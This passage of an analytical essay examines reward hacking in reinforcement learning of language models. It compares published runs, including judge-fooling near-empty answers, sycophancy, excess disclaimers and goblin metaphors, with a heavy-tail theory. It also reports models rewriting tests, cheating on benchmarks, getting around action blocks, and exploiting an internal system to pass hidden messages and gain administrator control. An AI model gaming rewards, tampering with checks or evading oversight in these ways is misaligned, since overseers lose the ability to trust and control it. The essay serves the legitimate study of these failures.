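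Exploitation also depended on how well honest answers scored. It occurred only on hard problems; on easy ones, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. The judges initially accepted about a fifth of all responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. Because GRPO scores each response relative to its group, an accepted exploit received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. A pattern must score above average to grow. In one run, Lyu and colleagues blocked the leading pattern and predicted that the next would take over. It did not, because the judge accepted it 30% of the time, only slightly more than the 26% for the average response.

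In three of four runs with two planted patterns, the policy switched from one exploit to another that the judge accepted more often. The second pattern reached the threshold for exploitation 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300, although its initial exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46. Once the first exploit filled most of each group, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate could still gain. In the fourth run, the better pattern had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, and the first exploit stayed. This run is a small empirical example of a policy narrowing before it finds a larger error.

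These experiments give the best evidence so far that the initial sampling rate determines which reward errors a run exploits first, but they used one small model, short runs and patterns the researchers already knew to look for. The 33 main runs with planted patterns also started from only three policies.

*SimHack* studied 325 training runs on programming problems with a planted loophole, which let the model write its own tests in some runs and hard-code the answers to visible examples in others. A policy that cheated more often before training did not always reach widespread cheating sooner. This only seems to contradict Lyu and colleagues' finding, because they compared patterns competing within one run, while *SimHack* compared different policies and training recipes. More samples per prompt tended to make cheating spread earlier, which fits the idea of exposure. Putting easy problems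 first tended to have the same effect, perhaps because the hard ones were then concentrated late in training, when few honest answers could compete.

*SimHack* also found that cheating spreads between problems. In the runs with visible examples, ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass those examples were fairly common at first and hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually took over. In a simulator fitted to the runs, this happened because of a few problems where reinforcing a cheat made cheating more likely on others. An exploit's sampling rate on one prompt can therefore understate how easily training will find it.

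Fine-tuning can change the starting rate before reinforcement learning begins. According to Lyu and colleagues' summary of *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that when about 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained cheating, the behavior resurfaced during reinforcement learning. It also carried over to a different set of programming problems, where, in the three most affected models, 10% to 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating. If fine-tuning raises a pattern's rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the inverse relation between exposure and time implies that training will exploit it about a hundred times sooner.

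## Training runs that ended in high-scoring bad outputs

Researchers and AI developers have also reported runs that went wrong without anyone planting an exploit. In many, the measured score kept rising while quality stalled or fell. Catastrophic Goodhart predicts this pattern, but almost any flawed reward produces it under enough optimization, even when its errors are light-tailed. To tell whether heavy tails caused a failure, one needs to know how often the base model produced the bad output, how large the scoring error was, how far the policy moved in KL, and what ended the run.

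### What a tail-driven failure would look like

In the failure that the theorems describe, the bad output is very rare at first, its score is enormous, and the policy hardly moves. The first and last of these constrain each other. If a class of outputs with base probability p makes up a share s of what the trained policy writes, the KL divergence is at least

s·log(s/p) + (1−s)·log[(1−s)/(1−p)].

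Increasing a class of responses from 10% of a policy's outputs to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.8 nats. If the class starts at 10^−9, reaching 90% requires at least 18.3 nats, but reaching 1% requires only 0.15. So when bad outputs take over most of a policy's responses, either they were fairly common to begin with or the KL divergence is large. In a low-KL failure, by contrast, 99 responses in 100 would be ordinary and one would have an extremely high score.

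Pass/fail rewards cannot produce this failure. Mroueh's bound applies with σ = ½ to any reward between 0 and 1, so the average reward can rise by at most √(KL/2), which is 0.27 at 0.15 nats. A run with such a reward can still end with a worthless policy, but only after moving substantially away from the base model.

The best-known errors in RLHF are common and moderate in size. Lambert cites long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful. A policy that always wrote at a length the base model reaches in one response out of ten would add 2.3 nats of KL divergence and gain a modest reward bonus on each answer. Flattery is similar. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model validate even grandiose claims by users, and Lambert explains that preference data can encourage this by giving too much weight to supportiveness. Neither error requires outputs that the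 base model almost never produces.

Lambert also mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because quirks of the reward model raise the score for doing so. This is the kind of error the heavy-tail account describes, but Lambert does not describe a particular run, so the size of the error and the policy's KL divergence are unknown.

### A collapse onto near-empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that collapsed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, sampling four answers to each. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence rose sharply.

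The researchers let the run finish and then tested the policy on 5,000 other questions. It answered 94% of them with the same stock phrase, which introduces a solution but doesn't give one. Nearly all the remaining answers were similar. The judge marked about 90% of these empty answers as correct.

The paper doesn't report how often the base model produced the phrase, but other evidence suggests that its probability was well above 10^−9. The run drew about 120,000 answers, and an output with a base probability of 10^−9 would have roughly one chance in 8,000 of appearing in that many samples from the base model. The phrase is also a normal way to begin a real answer, so the policy mainly had to learn to stop after it. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a smaller model produced 14 patterns of this type at a combined rate of about one in 9,000 responses. If the base model gave the phrase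 as its answer once in 10,000 times, a policy that gives it 94% of the time has a KL divergence of about 8.5 nats from the base model.

The scoring error was never more than 1, so heavy tails were not the cause. The KL penalty was too weak. With the run's KL coefficient of 0.01, a divergence of 8.5 nats subtracts only 0.085 from the objective. (Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for 0-or-1 rewards, would weaken the penalty further.) A policy that always gives the phrase has an objective value of about 0.81, and the value would still be 0.69 if the phrase had started with a probability of 10^−9. Unless the model could learn to answer more than about 80% of the questions honestly, the best policy available to it was also worthless. Training seems to have moved toward this bad optimum even though the phrase was initially rare.

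Chance also affects whether a run ends this way. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), five of ten GRPO runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed onto answers that the judge wrongly accepted. In a test with another judge, the policy never found the remaining weakness.

### Rising scores from learned reward models

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing against a preference reward model. The reward score rose continuously, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined. Patterns that the reward model favored spread to most responses and even to the models' reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score. Some of the movement away from the base model therefore brought no direct reward.

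This is closer to ordinary RLHF than the run with the judge, and a learned reward model's scores have no fixed upper limit. But patterns that come to appear in most responses must have been fairly common at first or have required many nats of KL divergence, so this was not the low-KL failure that the theorems describe. Baldo and colleagues reduced the problem by having a language model read samples during training and write penalties for undesirable behavior, which a judge then applied to every response. This allowed training to continue for longer and produced better final results. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the behaviors found, which suggests that the retrained model had other errors the policy could exploit.

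The same problem appeared early in RLHF, in a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues that Lambert reproduces. They split a set of preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimized a policy against one reward model and used the other only for testing. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. A class of outputs needs a base probability of about five in a million to have an even chance of appearing in that many samples, unless training reaches it in stages. The comparison also misses errors that the two reward models share, such as overrating long answers, because these raise both scores.

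### Higher reward without more success

In another group of runs, the reward comes from a program or a simple environment. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained two open models on tasks including a card game where the player combines four numbers to make 24. They normally began with supervised training on example solutions. When they skipped that stage, or began reinforcement learning from an early checkpoint, reward rose in some runs but the success rate stayed flat or low.

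The paper illustrates this with training curves but doesn't report a base rate, error size or KL divergence. Jin and colleagues report that, without supervised training, the base model follows the task so poorly that nearly all its scores are low. If the reward gives partial credit for a valid format, it may rise simply because the policy learns to format its answers without solving anything. In that case, the outputs that raise the reward would be common and their scoring errors small.

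In another of their runs, 400 steps of GRPO from Qwen2.5-7B, again without supervised training, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose slightly, from 12.1% to 13.3%. But the model's score on a safety benchmark fell from 74.5 to 6.5, and its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 33.9 to 15.2. This is a different kind of damage. A reward can cause it without badly overrating any single output, if the reward doesn't measure the abilities that the policy loses.

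*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in small environments with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Before any training on the tasks, leading models already scored well on the visible reward and poorly on the hidden measure. Training on the visible reward reliably raised it, while hidden performance stayed flat or got worse. In *Countdown-Code*, where the exploit was planted, true reward levelled off in two models and fell in two others when cheating began.

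### Reports from AI developers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a February 2026 training run in which Claude Mythos Preview began addressing notes to a reviewer, even in tasks that didn't mention one. The model also added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the training environments (the tasks and the programs that score them) before resuming the run.

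By April, Anthropic's staff were producing environments faster than the company could check them, and it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairs. The account omits how often the earlier model showed any of these behaviors, how much extra reward they earned, and how far the policy had moved. Models already write disclaimers, so excess disclaimers are more like excess length or flattery than like a one-in-a-billion output.

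The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI found mentions of goblins had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A reward used to train the model's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favored metaphors about creatures. That personality wrote only 2.5% of responses but produced 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes.

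This case probably involved very little KL divergence. If one response in 1,000 mentioned goblins beforehand, a 175% increase requires a divergence of at least 0.001 nats, and changing only this habit need not require much more. But nothing suggests that the scoring error was enormous, and the responses could still be useful. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and goblin mentions rose again in that model.

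*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes other cases. During training, coding agents from Alibaba's Qwen team tried to get around a block on certain actions that would have let them cheat. In a more serious case, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training. They first used it to pass messages and later gained administrator control. OpenAI discovered this after a crash in early July 2026, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate.

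A sequence of actions like that may well have been very rare in the starting model, so training can apparently reinforce complicated behavior that no one anticipated. But the published summary doesn't include the starting rate or the rewards. If the models received pass/fail rewards for completed tasks, an exploit would have scored no higher than an honest success.

### How close the cases come

The table compares these runs with the three features of a low-KL, tail-driven failure. Its last row is the planted experiment by Kwa and colleagues, which rewarded uses of the word "the".

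| Run | Very rare at first? | Very large scoring error? | Little total KL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-empty answers | Probably about one in 10,000 | No, at most 1 | No, probably 8 nats or more |
| Counseling and creative writing | Unknown | Unknown | Not if the patterns were rare |
| Card game from an early checkpoint | Probably not | Probably not | Unknown |
| Disclaimers in Mythos Preview | Probably not | Unknown | Unknown |
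| Mentions of goblins | Uncommon | No sign of it | Probably |
| Planted reward for "the" | Yes, below 10^−90 | Yes, above 10^9 | No, around 200 nats |

None of the unplanned runs is a known example of the predicted failure. The near-empty answers come closest to the predicted rarity, and the goblin outputs come closest to the predicted low KL, but neither case involved a very large reward error. The planted run had a rare output and a huge reward error, but its KL was not low.

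These runs show that training can optimize a flawed score until the outputs are useless or strange. This doesn't require heavy-tailed reward errors. Most of the errors were common enough for a policy to sample early in training, and a modest advantage in score was enough to make them spread.

### What case reports leave out

Published failures are a poor sample of training runs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues investigated their collapse because it was striking, and that investigation led to the rest of their paper. Developers can report only the problems they notice. Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about environments as false positives, and that it detected Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards only late in training. In September 2026, Anthropic said it was setting up a process to regularly publish findings about model behavior beyond its system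 cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Even with fuller reports, calculating how often runs fail would also require counting the runs that went well.

Selective reporting could hide low-KL failures in particular. If 1% of responses are nonsense with enormous scores, someone who reads 50 responses has a 61% chance of seeing no nonsense. The jump in average reward would be obvious, but an engineer might treat it as a bug, correct the reward and restart the run without publishing anything. The lack of published examples is therefore only moderate evidence that such failures are rare.

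Stopping a run early can also make it look safe. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied models that could rewrite the tests for their code. They first tried to cheat and failed, then went back to solving the problems legitimately, and later cheated successfully. If the run had stopped in the middle phase, training would have seemed to have fixed the problem. Anthropic's decision to roll its run back was sensible, but it similarly means that no one knows whether the behavior would have grown, levelled off or given way to a larger error.

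Missing base rates should be easier to supply. A run with a KL penalty normally computes the base model's probability for each sampled response, so developers could report that probability for the bad responses with almost no extra work. It is close to the exploit's base rate when the exploit is a fixed phrase. If many different strings can carry out the exploit, researchers could sample the base model and count how often the exploit appears.

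The size of errors is harder to recover from published results. If a developer clips rewards to lie between −5 and 5, the logs may record an error of 1,000 as 5. Clipping also removes the incentive that the theorems depend on, so a clipped run is little evidence of what would have happened with the raw reward. GRPO's normalization similarly limits how much an outlier affects each update. To show whether their rewards have heavy tails, developers would need to record scores before clipping or normalization.

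### More samples, longer runs and more capable policies

Published runs may be too small to find the worst errors. The 325 runs in *SimHack* drew more than 19.3 million responses in total. Even if all of these had come from the base model, they would have had only about a 2% chance of including an output with base probability 10^−9. It is less clear that larger runs would be different. As described earlier, more samples per prompt tended to make cheating start sooner, but its timing was noisy. Using five runs of a training recipe to predict the median onset of cheating in five more runs of the same recipe gave an average error of 24%.

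In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from an evaluator's answers to questions about each solution. Accuracy rose and then levelled off. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while reward kept increasing, because the policy had learned to make the evaluator approve incorrect solutions. Stopping early would have avoided the collapse but left the weakness in place. Giving the evaluator the true answers for just 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. This is good evidence that a run can appear successful for a long time before it fails, but weaker evidence for heavy-tailed reward errors, since an evaluator that already approves everything presumably can't give a higher score.

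Evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Rogero cites one study in which they generally did, another in which they cheated less, and differences between model families within studies. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested on them. By contrast, *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, a lower rate than all earlier models, and on 20% when told not to cheat. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, a 7-billion-parameter policy solved more problems than a half-billion-parameter one and exploited the judge less, though it still did so sometimes.

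These are mostly rates of cheating, and the remaining cheating can become more elaborate even as the rate falls. Rogero concludes that the methods have become more sophisticated. Some models also cheat often. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had an auditing model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a software benchmark, and judged that 63% of its successes came from retrieving a known solution. If such a model were trained further on a similar reward, the exploit would already be common at the start.

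Capability mainly changes how rare an exploit is. A weak policy has to find a long sequence of unusual actions by chance, while a strong one may plan the sequence and carry it out at the first attempt. If so, a calculation that starts from the weak policy's base probability of 10^−9 understates the risk from the stronger model.

Greater capability doesn't by itself make the scoring error larger. If passing a test earns a reward of 1, an agent can't get more than 1 by cheating, however capable it is. The error could grow with capability if developers reward agents for quantities that have no natural limit. For example, an agent might be rewarded in proportion to how much faster it makes a program run, and find a way to bring the measured time close to zero. Its score could be thousands of times that of an honest solution, and a policy that cheated only occasionally would have a very high average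 reward. Training a capable agent on such a reward, without clipping or normalization, would test the theory far better than any of the reported runs.
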